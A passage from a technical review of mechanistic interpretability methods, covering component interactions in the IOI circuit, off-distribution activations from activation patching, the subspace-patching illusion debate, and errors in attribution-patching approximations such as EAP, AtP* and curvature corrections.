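The new result doesn't settle the matter, because Wang and colleagues measured direct effects, while the retest measured total effects. A head could write more strongly towards "Mary" after the name movers are gone and still show the same total effect if later layers offset the increase. Gong and colleagues found that an increase in importance picks out the known backup heads almost perfectly, which also suggests that the answer depends on how researchers measure importance.

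### What the sign of an interaction means

For some pairs of components, though not all, the sign of the cross-interaction shows whether they are backups or work in series. For example, all 36 pairings of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head had a negative cross-interaction, as the AND model predicts for heads that depend on each other.

But the S-inhibition heads had positive cross-interactions with both negative name movers, even though S-inhibition heads and negative name movers don't back each other up. Removing S-inhibition head 8.6 halved the harmful effect of negative name mover 10.7, from −1.25 to −0.62. The cross-interaction is positive because the harmful effect moved towards zero. It would also be positive if a backup head started to help, so the sign alone can't distinguish the two cases.

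Researchers also interpret the same sign of interaction in opposite ways. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) ablated attention heads and MLP neurons in several medical language models. In AlphaMed-8B, ablating both together did about 24% less damage than the sum of the separate ablations, which the paper interprets as redundancy. But in the OR model, redundant parts have a joint effect larger than the sum. The AND model produces a joint effect smaller than the sum, so the AlphaMed-8B result could equally mean that one pathway depends on the other. The result is also a single measurement that nobody has replicated.

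*The Communication Map of a Transformer* describes a similar shortfall as overlap. It compares the effects of ablating five induction heads, the rest of their larger group, and the whole group. In the four models where the five heads mattered on their own, the effects of ablating the two parts separately added up to well over the effect of ablating the whole group. In GPT-2 medium and large, ablating the five heads reduced the model's gain from seeing a sequence twice by less than 5%, which looks more like an OR structure.

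### Can researchers measure all the interactions?

Vaidyanathan's group argues that interactions are informative and that researchers should report them instead of trying to remove them. The IOI results support this, since interactions were fairly consistent within most groups of heads and revealed roles that neither ranking showed alone. But the group could interpret them only because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what the heads do. The group acknowledges that in a model whose functions are spread over many components, each interaction would be a mixture that is hard to interpret. A large interaction is at least a sign that a head's score won't carry over to a different state of the model.

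That warning is cheap. Measuring the interaction of every head in GPT-2 small takes two patched runs per head, plus the clean and corrupted runs, or 290 runs for each pair of prompts. Chen's group use the same idea to find circuits. They run a search in both directions and sort the connections:

- **AND:** only noising finds the connection.
- **OR:** only denoising finds it.
- **Sum:** both find it.

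On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, connections mostly behaved as expected from their labels. Removing one OR connection did little damage, and after one AND connection was removed, removing a second did little more. OR connections into a component came almost entirely from heads with the same role, while AND connections tended to come from heads with different roles. Combining the two directions also made circuits vary less between random seeds.

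However, the combined circuits were no more faithful than those from noising alone. The labels also depend on where each search stops. If the noising search keeps many more connections than the denoising search, some sums will be mislabeled as ANDs. Chen and colleagues keep the same number of connections in each direction, which is a reasonable convention but doesn't guarantee the right labels.

The number of tests needed rises steeply when heads are tested in groups. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and the 26 heads of the IOI circuit alone have about 67 million possible combinations. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) therefore used only ten IOI heads, which made it possible to run all 1,024 combinations. Restoring head 10.0 changed the logit difference by between −0.25 and +0.78, depending on which of the other nine heads were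 active. Restoring head 8.6 increased the logit difference in every combination, but the increase ranged from 0.32 to 1.82.

Testing every pair of components is not enough, because an effect can depend on three at once. Suppose three components can each be on or off, and the answer is "yes" if an odd number are on. If the third is randomly on half the time, knowing the state of the first two doesn't help predict the answer. Aghilar and colleagues proved that some standard pairwise scores are zero for every pair in this case. Other pairwise scores spread the three-way effect over the pairs, so pairs seem to interact when only the full set of three does.

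Sampling can reduce the computation needed to find interactions if the interactions follow a pattern. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests a random sample of combinations, fits decision trees to the model's outputs and extracts the most important interactions from the trees. When applied to attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, it could remove more heads than a method that only adds up individual effects.

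The shortcut relies on interactions among many parts usually coming with interactions among fewer of those same parts. Butler and colleagues found that this was usually true for the words of film reviews and for captioned images, but these are inputs, not components of a model. The method could easily miss the three-way interaction in the odd-number example, which has no smaller interactions.

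## When a patch creates activations the model never produces

A component's measured effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing, and a patch can create off-distribution activations, which are internal states the model would not reach on any ordinary input. Gaussian noise probably creates them, as the name movers' disrupted attention suggested, but swapping activations between two real prompts can too.

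Suppose a layer has two coordinates, and ordinary prompts always give activations within a distance of 1 from the origin. One prompt gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Patching the first coordinate from the first prompt into the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin, so no ordinary prompt produces it. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved that if the natural activations fill a convex shape (one without dents or holes), some patch will produce an activation outside it unless the shape is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

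They also checked three common methods on Llama-based models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One adds the average difference between activations on two kinds of prompt, one replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it from learned features, and one swaps a learned subspace. With all three, the altered activations differed from natural ones more than two sets of natural activations differed from each other.

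### Harmless and harmful divergence

An unnatural activation doesn't necessarily give a wrong result. The next layer multiplies the activation by a weight matrix, which maps some directions to zero. A change along these directions, which form the matrix's null space, doesn't affect later layers. Similarly, if later layers use only the sign of a number, changing it from 5 to 2 has no effect on the answer, even if 2 never occurs alongside the other values in that layer.

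Divergence is harmful when it produces the expected output through a mechanism that the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues showed this with a small circuit that gives a positive score to class A inputs and a score of zero to class B inputs. They added the average difference between the classes to the activations of two class B inputs. The scores became 0.5 and 0.25, the same two scores that ordinary class A inputs get, so the experiment appeared to succeed. But the 0.5 came entirely from a unit that stays at zero on every ordinary input of either class. When they moved that activation to the nearest point between the ordinary class A activations, the score returned to zero.

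The damage can also stay hidden until the context changes, so an experimenter who tests only one context can miss it. In an extended version of the circuit, the same altered activation still gives class A in most contexts, but a context signal of 0.8 changes the answer to a third class. Without the alteration, that signal is too weak to change the answer.

The route a patch's effect takes matters if the claim is that the model normally uses a direction, but it may not matter if the aim is only to show that the direction can control the answer.

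### How patching one direction can mislead

Heads and MLP layers usually handle several kinds of information at once, so researchers often look for a single direction that represents one concept. To patch along a direction *v* of length 1, they change only the part of the activation that lies along it:

patched activation = B's activation + (A's projection on *v* − B's projection on *v*) × *v*

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can work even in a component that plays no part in the behaviour. The patched direction must be the sum of a disconnected part, which varies with the concept but can't affect the output, and an unrelated dormant part, which can affect the output but doesn't vary with the concept.

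Their toy network makes this concrete. The input *x* is +1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, and the network should output *x*. The signal travels along a bypass, past a component with two coordinates. The first coordinate also copies *x*, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0, although later layers would double it if it ever changed:

output = bypass + 2 × second coordinate

The component's activation is therefore (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B. Patching from A into B along the diagonal direction, (0.71, 0.71), works like this:

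1. A's projection on the diagonal is 0.71 and B's is −0.71, a difference of 1.41.
2. Multiplying 1.41 by the direction gives (1, 1).
3. Adding this to B's activation gives (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).
4. The bypass still carries −1, so the output is −1 + 2 × 1 = +1.

The output is now what prompt A would give, although the patch never touched the bypass.

| Patched from A into B | Component afterwards | Bypass | Output |
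|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Whole component | (1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Diagonal direction | (0, 1) | −1 | +1 |
| Bypass | (−1, 0) | +1 | +1 |

Patching one direction inside the component flips the answer, even though patching the whole component has no effect. The one-direction patch causes the difference in the first coordinate to change the second, which is always 0 on real prompts.

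This can easily happen in the MLP layers of transformers. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes to a residual stream with only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden activation can't affect its output. The layer has disconnected directions because its hidden neurons still pick up most of the information in the stream, and dormant ones because its output matrix can write almost anything to the stream. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect misleading directions in most MLP layers between two communicating components, though their argument is informal.

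### The test on indirect objects

In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads send a signal that makes the name movers avoid either the first or the second name in the sentence. Makelov's group looked for a direction that carries this signal. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it changes the model's answer as intended.

They ran the search at the final token, in two places between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. One was the residual stream after layer 8 (counting from zero), which has to carry the signal. The other was the hidden activation of that layer's MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little. The patches swapped activations between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names, and a successful patch makes the model prefer the wrong name. A fall of 100% in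 the logit difference removes the model's preference, and a larger fall reverses it.

| Patched | MLP: fall in logit difference | MLP: answers flipped | Stream: fall in logit difference | Stream: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction from DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
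| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The MLP behaves much like the toy component. Patching all of it slightly helps the right answer, while patching one direction in it removes almost half of the model's preference. Most of that effect goes away without the disconnected part, which can't affect the output by itself. The direction in the residual stream hardly depends on its disconnected part. (For the stream, "disconnected" means only that the three name movers' queries ignore it, since other heads may not.)

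Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers tested the directions on new names, objects and sentence templates. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, and DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect. A layer with random weights has learned nothing about names, so finding such a direction can't show that a layer represents the order of the names.

### Should this count as an illusion?

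Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that even a good direction can have a disconnected part, because natural activations nearly always vary in directions that later layers ignore. They call the results discoveries about how networks represent information. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, is an author of both this reply and the 2024 conference version of Makelov et al.'s paper.

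Their best argument uses the toy network. They treated the bypass and the two coordinates as one hidden layer and tested the bypass, which is the correct direction, by removing its disconnected part. Only 20% of the effect remained, so the correct direction failed the test. By the same calculation, the misleading diagonal keeps 40%. Rescaling the shortened directions to length 1 raises both figures to 100%. With or without rescaling, the test can't identify the correct direction in this network.

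Makelov and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They noted that the labels in the toy network are artificial, because rotating the coordinates of its hidden layer makes the misleading direction the correct one. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream, and they saw good reason to treat these as separate components. They also accepted another description of the result, in which the MLP represents the order of the names twice and the two effects cancel, but they found it implausible that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components does this.

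Wu's group also argues that flipping 4.2% of answers is effectively a null result. They reproduced the figure but say their own studies routinely reach much higher ones, such as about 85% on a reasoning task in Alpaca. They add that a percentage fall in logit difference can exaggerate an effect, since lowering the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 cuts the logit difference by about 50%. But GPT-2 small starts with a large logit difference on this task, so losing 47% of it is substantial. Makelov's group argues that several components usually share a signal, and that three components with this much influence would reliably change the answer.

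The two groups mostly agree about the measurements. The result with random weights supports Makelov and colleagues on the practical question, because it shows that a search can succeed in a layer regardless of what that layer has learned. Wu and colleagues are right that the 4.2% figure should have made any researcher suspicious. A stronger misleading direction would be harder to spot, so Makelov's group recommends searching in the residual stream, where no earlier signal at that position can bypass the patch, and checking which components write to the direction and read from it.

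### Locating a fact and editing it

The same problem may explain a puzzling result about factual recall. Meng and colleagues' noise experiments, known as causal tracing, suggested that facts are stored in the early-middle MLP layers. The same group developed ROME, which edits an MLP layer's output weights so that the model gives a new answer, such as "Rome" for the location of the Eiffel Tower. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best there. But *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that the traced location scarcely predicts where an edit will work, and that edits can succeed even in layers where tracing didn't locate the fact.

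ROME makes a rank-one edit, which adds the product of two vectors, *a* and *b*, to the weight matrix *W*. For a hidden activation *x*, the edit and a patch along *v* from another activation *x′* add the following to the layer's output:

- edit: (*b* · *x*) × *a*
- patch: (*v* · *x′* − *v* · *x*) × *Wv*

Each edit takes a single number from the hidden activation and uses it to scale a fixed output vector. It can therefore work the same way as the misleading patch, detecting the subject through a direction that normally has no effect and writing the new answer through a direction that is normally dormant. This means the edit can succeed even if the layer never stored the old fact.

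Makelov and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 XL. An ordinary patch uses a direction of fixed length, so it can't match a ROME edit. They therefore let the length vary and pushed the activation's projection towards zero instead of towards its value on another prompt. This nearly reproduced ROME's effect across many middle layers. They scored each edit by how far it moved the new answer's probability towards 1, where a score of 1 is complete success. After they removed the disconnected part of the direction, every score was below 0.001.

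The link also works in the other direction. In the conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) took 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL recalled correctly and used DAS to find a patch for each pair that changed one answer to the other. The patches often worked, but patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect. They proved that each patch has a rank-one edit with the same output at the patched token. The edit applies to every token, not just the patched one, but this difference barely affected the model's predictions.

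Wu and colleagues criticise the experiment on pairs of facts because it fitted and tested each direction on the same pair. Such a direction may only represent "give this answer", and would probably fail on other facts. This is a good reason not to use the direction to locate knowledge, but a weaker objection to the explanation of editing, since ROME also fits each edit to a single fact.

This account explains how an edit can work in the wrong layer, but it doesn't show that causal tracing finds the right one. The traced location is uncertain because it depended heavily on the use of noise. A successful edit doesn't confirm that location, since the edit would probably have worked elsewhere too.

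### Detecting harmful divergence

Grant and colleagues proposed a procedure for separating harmless divergence from the harmful kind:

1. Find the natural activations closest to the patched one, among those that belong to the intended answer.
2. Fit a flat surface through them and measure the part of the patched activation that sticks out of it.
3. Add that part to many natural activations and see whether the output changes.
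4. Call the divergence harmless if the largest change is below a chosen tolerance.

They published this without test results and warned that it could miss effects that appear only in some contexts. They did test a way to reduce divergence by penalizing DAS for moving patched activations away from natural ones that should mean the same thing. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the divergence with no loss of accuracy. In small synthetic networks, directions with less divergence also worked better on classes they hadn't been fitted to. Staying closer to natural activations reduces the risk of a hidden pathway but doesn't eliminate it.

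To test a detector, researchers need to know which patches succeeded for the wrong reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) made this identifiable by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she" after "The king from Paris said that". Each planted unit fires only if a signal exceeds its highest value on any test prompt, so the model's ordinary answers don't change. If a patch gives the expected answer only when the pathways are on, it succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

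Liu and Chen also propose their own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC). It reruns a patched model while holding every later MLP neuron, at the final token, within the range it takes on natural prompts with the same answer:

HPC = logit difference lost under these limits / typical natural logit difference

Suppose a patch gives the expected answer by a margin of 3, the limits reduce the margin to 0.5, and the typical margin is 2.5. HPC is then (3 − 0.5) / 2.5 = 1, so unnatural activity added as much to the margin as a normal prompt typically produces. A combination of neurons can be unnatural even if every neuron is within its usual range, so one variant first moves each layer's activation towards nearby natural ones.

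The table gives the lowest and highest average scores across models and tasks, counting only patches that produced the expected answer. A score is the chance that the detector ranks a patch that succeeded through the wrong mechanism above a genuine success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Some neurons leave their usual range | Only the combination is unnatural |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from natural activations at the patch | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
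| Grant and colleagues' procedure | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| HPC | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| HPC, moved towards natural activations first | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Patches that used a planted pathway tended to stay closer to natural activations than genuine successes did, so using distance to tell them apart was often worse than guessing. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small change alter the answer, whereas the real mechanism often needs a larger one. A patched activation that looks normal is therefore weak evidence that the patch worked through the real mechanism.

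HPC does much better in the middle column, but it was designed to find that kind of pathway. For some of those pathways, limiting the neurons is nearly the same operation as the one that defines the right answer. The last column is a fairer test, but its results vary too much to rely on. On the pronoun task, the more elaborate variant scored 0.85 in Pythia-1.4B but only 0.48 in Qwen2.5-7B.

The planted pathways also show how readily a search uses a shortcut. When Liu and Chen ran DAS on the pronoun task in models with the more visible pathways, 81–100% of its successes got most of their margin from the planted units. In GPT-2 small, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut this share from nearly all to under 5%, while lowering the success rate only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they barred DAS from the directions that carry the real signal, at least 92% of the remaining successes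 were false even with the penalty.

These results don't show how common hidden pathways are in ordinary models. In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful patches from standard methods had an HPC above 1. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on the "is" or "are" task exceeded 1 when the researchers barred DAS from the main directions. These successes are only suspected of using hidden pathways, because nobody knows the true mechanism and self-repair could distort the measurement. The low percentages are also limited evidence that hidden pathways are rare, because the same cut-off missed many false successes in the models with planted pathways. It caught 80–94% of them when neurons left their usual range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of activations was unnatural.

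### The same experiment on another GPU

Liu and Chen also reran one GPT-2 configuration with the same code, settings and random seed on a different graphics processor. Among successful patches, the score of Grant and colleagues' procedure fell from 0.72, which is moderately useful, to 0.51, which is no better than guessing. HPC fell from 0.86 to 0.76. The number of wrong-mechanism successes dropped from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853, so the scores from the two runs cover different sets of cases.

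This happens because small numerical differences between processors change both the directions DAS finds and the matrix calculations used to measure divergence. Scores were much steadier on the easier question of which of all the patches, successful or not, relied mainly on the planted pathways. HPC scored 1.00 on both processors there. This was a single configuration, so 0.21 isn't a typical margin of error, but it shows that fixing the random seed doesn't make such a result reproducible. Liu and Chen therefore base their conclusions on averages over many configurations.

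## Errors from gradient approximations of patching

Exact patching requires a separate run of the model for every component on every prompt. Patching all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 500 IOI sentences takes 72,000 runs, which is manageable for such a small model, but patching every neuron in a large model is not. AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) treats each neuron at each token position as a separate component, so the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla has 2.7 billion of them on one prompt of 1,024 tokens. At ten runs per second, patching them all would take more than eight years.

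Researchers often first estimate the effect of patching each component, then patch only those that look important. Errors in these estimates can make a component look useless even when exact patching would rank it near the top.

### Estimating a patch from a gradient

Suppose a component has activation *a* on the clean prompt, and a patch changes it by *δ*. If *M* is the model's score, such as the logit difference, then:

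exact effect = *M*(*a* + *δ*) − *M*(*a*)

A negative effect here means that the patch lowered the score. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, treats *M* as a straight line near *a*:

estimated effect = gradient of *M* at *a* · *δ*

The gradient lists how fast the score changes with each coordinate of the activation. If the gradient is (0.6, −0.2) and the patch changes the activation by (0.5, −1), the estimated change in the score is 0.6 × 0.5 + (−0.2) × (−1) = 0.5. Backpropagation, the algorithm that calculates gradients during training, gives the gradient for every activation in a single backward pass. Each pair of prompts therefore needs only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, however many components the model has.

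The estimate fails when the score changes nonlinearly between the two activations. Suppose a head divides its attention between "Mary" and one other token, and "Mary" matches the query better by a margin *d*. The softmax then gives "Mary" a weight of 1 / (1 + e^−*d*). If a patch to the key lowers *d* from 8 to −2, the weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. Attribution patching instead multiplies the slope at 8, which is only 0.000335, by the change in *d* of −10, and estimates a change of about −0.003. The softmax is saturated at 8, so small changes in the margin hardly affect the weight, and the gradient there contains no information about the steep part of the curve near *d* = 0.

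The slope at −2 is 0.105, so the estimate for raising *d* from −2 to 8 is 1.05. The exact noising and denoising effects have the same size, 0.88, but their estimates differ by a factor of about 300. A researcher who compared the two estimates would wrongly infer a large interaction.

### Two ways to miss an important component

Kramár's group identified saturation as one of two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components. To fix it, they recalculate the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key, then use the gradient only for the rest of the model. In the example, this gives the correct change in the weight, −0.88. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two extra runs.

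The other reason is cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the score by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient approximation estimates the indirect effect as −1.00, an error of 11%, the estimated total is zero. Self-repair probably makes such near-cancellations common.

The fix, called GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, recalculates all the estimates, and averages their absolute values. If one layer carries the neuron's whole indirect effect, blocking the gradient through that layer leaves an estimate of 1.00, so the average is no longer zero. GradDrop takes one backward pass per layer.

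Kramár and colleagues call the method with both fixes AtP\*. They tested it on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, mostly on single pairs of prompts. For attention in the largest model, most of the improvement came from the softmax fix. GradDrop recovered three neurons that plain attribution patching had badly underrated. Two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which is consistent with cancellation, but the third had no direct effect. GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because cancellation often depends on the prompt.

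They recommend patching the top-ranked components exactly, which reveals any whose importance the gradient exaggerated. To check for components that the ranking missed, they patch random groups of the rest and calculate an upper limit on the size of any missed effect. That limit assumes that effects roughly add up, so it is less trustworthy where components interact strongly. They tested only how well the method ranks components, not how accurately it estimates the size of each effect.

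### Scoring connections

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same idea to connections. Each connection has a sender, whose output changes between the prompts, and a receiver, whose input affects the score:

EAP score = (sender's corrupted output − its clean output) · gradient at the receiver's input

EAP keeps the connections with the largest absolute scores as the circuit. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared it with ACDC, a slower search that patches connections one at a time. On two of three tasks, EAP was better at recovering circuits that people had found by hand. But its estimates were inaccurate on the Python documentation task, where the scores explained only 27% of the variation in exact patching effects. Syed and colleagues concluded that the scores made effects look about twice as large as they were. Such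 rough scores can still identify much of a circuit if the important connections score far enough above the rest.

EAP can't use KL divergence from the clean run as its metric. That divergence is at its minimum of zero in the clean run, so its gradient there is zero and every connection gets a score of zero.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) addressed both this problem and saturation with EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients). It runs the model on several blends, usually five, of the clean and corrupted token embeddings and uses the average gradient in the EAP formula. If a curve is flat at the clean end, some of the blends are likely to fall on its steep part.

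Two formulas with the same name can give different estimates because they use different blends. Hanna's formula includes the fully clean input but leaves out the fully corrupted one, while the formula in a 2026 paper by Li and Subramani does the reverse. If the margin in the softmax example moved evenly between its two values, five blends would give −0.75 with the first formula and −0.96 with the second. Both are far better than −0.003.

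On six tasks in GPT-2 small, circuits from EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those from EAP. The difference was largest on subject-verb agreement and naming a word's category. EAP's agreement circuits didn't work at all below 1,000 connections, partly because EAP gave a low score to the essential connection from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer. On IOI, both methods levelled off at about 60% faithfulness when scored by logit difference, whereas circuits chosen by exact patching quickly passed 80%.

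The evidence is mixed on whether EAP-IG works better than EAP because it estimates exact patching more closely. EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with exact effects on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. But EAP-IG's errors weren't consistently smaller than EAP's, and its ranking of all the connections was further from the exact ranking. Hanna and colleagues suggest that EAP-IG does better on the few connections that matter most.

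EAP-IG also measures a different effect from patching a single component, because it blends the inputs and so changes every component at once. Per-head integrated gradients instead change one head's activation in steps and hold the others at their clean values, so with enough steps the result should approach the exact effect of patching that head.

### Correcting for curvature

Instead of averaging gradients, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, calculate the largest part of the error:

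exact effect − estimated effect = ½ *δ*ᵀ*Hδ* + remainder

*H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the component's activation. It measures how the gradient changes as the activation changes, including the effects of all later layers. The quadratic form *δ*ᵀ*Hδ* is the curvature in the direction of the patch, multiplied by the square of the patch's length. For example, if the later layers square a single number and a patch raises it from 1 to 3, the exact effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at 1 is 2, so attribution patching estimates the effect as 2 × 2 = 4. The second derivative is also 2, so half the quadratic form is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which is exactly the amount the estimate misses.

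Computing the full Hessian *H* would be impractical, but differentiating gradient · *δ* gives the Hessian-vector product *Hδ* directly. On Pythia-410M, the corrected estimates took 2.8 times as long as plain attribution patching.

Zhang and Wang also use the quadratic form to flag estimates that may be wrong:

reliability score = |quadratic form| / (2 × |first-order estimate|)

Despite the name, a high score means the estimate is unreliable. If the first-order estimate is 0.4 and the quadratic form is 0.6, the score is 0.6 / (2 × 0.4) = 0.75. The missing term is half the quadratic form, or 0.3, which is three quarters as large as the estimate. Adding it gives a corrected estimate of 0.7.

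In Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. Zhang and Wang propose correcting only the flagged components to save time, but calculating the score already produces the quadratic form, so a single correction takes no extra computation. The score is more useful for choosing which components to patch exactly or correct in several steps.

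Local curvature can't replace this calculation. A neuron's local curvature is the second derivative of its activation function, which takes little compute but leaves out the effects of later layers. Across three models, curvature through the whole network differed from local curvature by a factor of 2 to 66, and the two were almost uncorrelated (*r* = 0.04). Corrections based on local curvature gave errors above 750%, far worse than making no correction.

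A simpler precaution is to measure neurons after their activation function. In Pythia-410M, attribution patching had a median error of 35% for neurons measured before the function and 4% for neurons measured after it, because the gradient no longer had to approximate the function's curve.

### Results up to 9 billion parameters

Zhang and Wang compared the estimates with exact patching of attention heads. The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. The last column is for a method that splits each patch into five smaller steps and corrects each step separately.

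| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, IOI | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
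| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The best result at 8 billion parameters was on IOI, where five steps reduced the error by 82%. On factual prompts, the error in Gemma 2 9B fell by only 6%, and the estimates were still poor. The difference may not be due only to the task, since the IOI prompts swapped names while the factual prompts replaced a word with a random token.

In Pythia-410M, correcting once for curvature at the starting point more than doubled the error on IOI, because the patches were so large that this curvature poorly predicted the rest of the path. Using five steps fixed the overshoot but still left an error of 18%. Per-head integrated gradients had similar errors, 17.3% at 10 steps and 18.5% at 35. More steps should bring that method closer to the exact effect, so something other than curvature probably causes much of the remaining error, perhaps a mismatch between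 the quantities being compared.

A single correction can also be too small. In the softmax example, at a margin of 8, the curvature is almost as small as the slope, so one correction moves the estimate only from −0.003 to −0.020, when the true change is −0.88. The reliability score of 5 correctly indicates that the estimate is unreliable. Correcting in five steps gives −0.95, which is much closer to the true change.

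Attribution patching often ranks heads well despite these errors. On IOI in GPT-2 small, its top 26 heads included 25 of the 26 with the largest exact effects. The missing head was 4.11, which Wang's group had identified as a previous token head. This head ranked seventh by exact patching, with an effect of 0.765, but attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.174 and ranked it 27th. One correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

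### What the corrections cost

For Llama 3.1 8B, Zhang and Wang estimate that per-head integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task, because each of the 1,024 heads needs ten runs and ten backward passes on every prompt. A single second-order correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task on the larger models.

That comparison makes the correction look better than it should. Exact patching needs only one run per head per prompt, so computing integrated gradients separately for each head takes more compute than the measurement it approximates. With 50 prompts, exact patching of every head in Llama 3.1 8B takes 51,200 short runs, which many research groups have enough compute to do. Gradient estimates save far more compute when there are tens of thousands of neurons or connections to test.

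The reduction in compute also depends on getting many corrections from one calculation. Zhang and Wang describe a version that computes the corrections for all components in two backward passes. But if all the activations change together, each component's share of the Hessian-vector product also includes its interactions with the others, so it can differ from the correction for patching that component alone.

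### Learning the correction from exact measurements

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) introduces Guided-AP, which avoids second derivatives. It exactly patches a small, representative sample of components, takes the median error of their estimates, and adds it to the estimate for every unmeasured component. For example, if the median sampled effect is 0.02 above its estimate, an unmeasured component's estimate rises from 0.10 to 0.12. The method uses its remaining exact patches on the components with the largest estimates.

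This works if most errors on a prompt have the same sign, which they often do. The researchers used 256 exact measurements per layer and compared the result with spending the same computing time on exactly patching only the neurons with the largest estimates. Guided-AP reduced the average error by 17–26% in Gemma 2 9B, 11–24% in Qwen3-14B and 14–18% in Qwen3-32B, where 256 measurements covered only about 1% of a layer's neurons. The sample has to be representative. Taking the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates instead made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

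A component's error also tends to recur across prompts for the same task, so measurements on earlier prompts can help correct estimates of its average effect on later ones. This correction reduced the error by 75–79% on factual prompts in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but increased it by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues estimate that where the correction helps, it takes 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as the initial measurements used.

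In a smaller comparison on Gemma 2 9B, Guided-AP was more accurate than second-order corrections and integrated gradients at the settings tested. It is probably the better choice for getting reasonable estimates for thousands of neurons. Its advantage is smaller for finding only the top ten, since Guided-AP and exactly patching the neurons with the largest estimates both found nearly all of them in that model.

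### Errors that remain in exact patching

All these corrections aim to reproduce exact patching, so even a perfect correction would have the same problems. For example, a perfect estimate of the noising effects on IOI with three unrelated names would rank name mover 9.6 among the most harmful heads in GPT-2 small. A perfect estimate would be just as misleading if the corrupted prompt left out part of the mechanism or the patch activated a hidden pathway.

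Because components interact, a circuit still needs to be tested as a whole, even when the effect of each component has been estimated accurately. In the benchmark tests that Zhang and Wang completed, circuits from the five-step correction were more faithful than those from EAP and EAP-IG on both measures in five of six cases. On IOI in Gemma 2 2B, though, the plain EAP circuit behaved most like the full model.

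*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) searches for circuits without using corrupted prompts. It ranks components by finding directions that the gradients of the model's parameters share across many prompts for a task. But it evaluates the ranking by replacing the top components' activations with corrupted ones, so the choice of corrupted prompt still affects how good the method appears.

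## How much results vary with the sample and the wording of prompts

Even an exact score for every component on one prompt says little about a behaviour in general, because the scores change from prompt to prompt. Circuit searches deal with this by averaging, usually in three steps:

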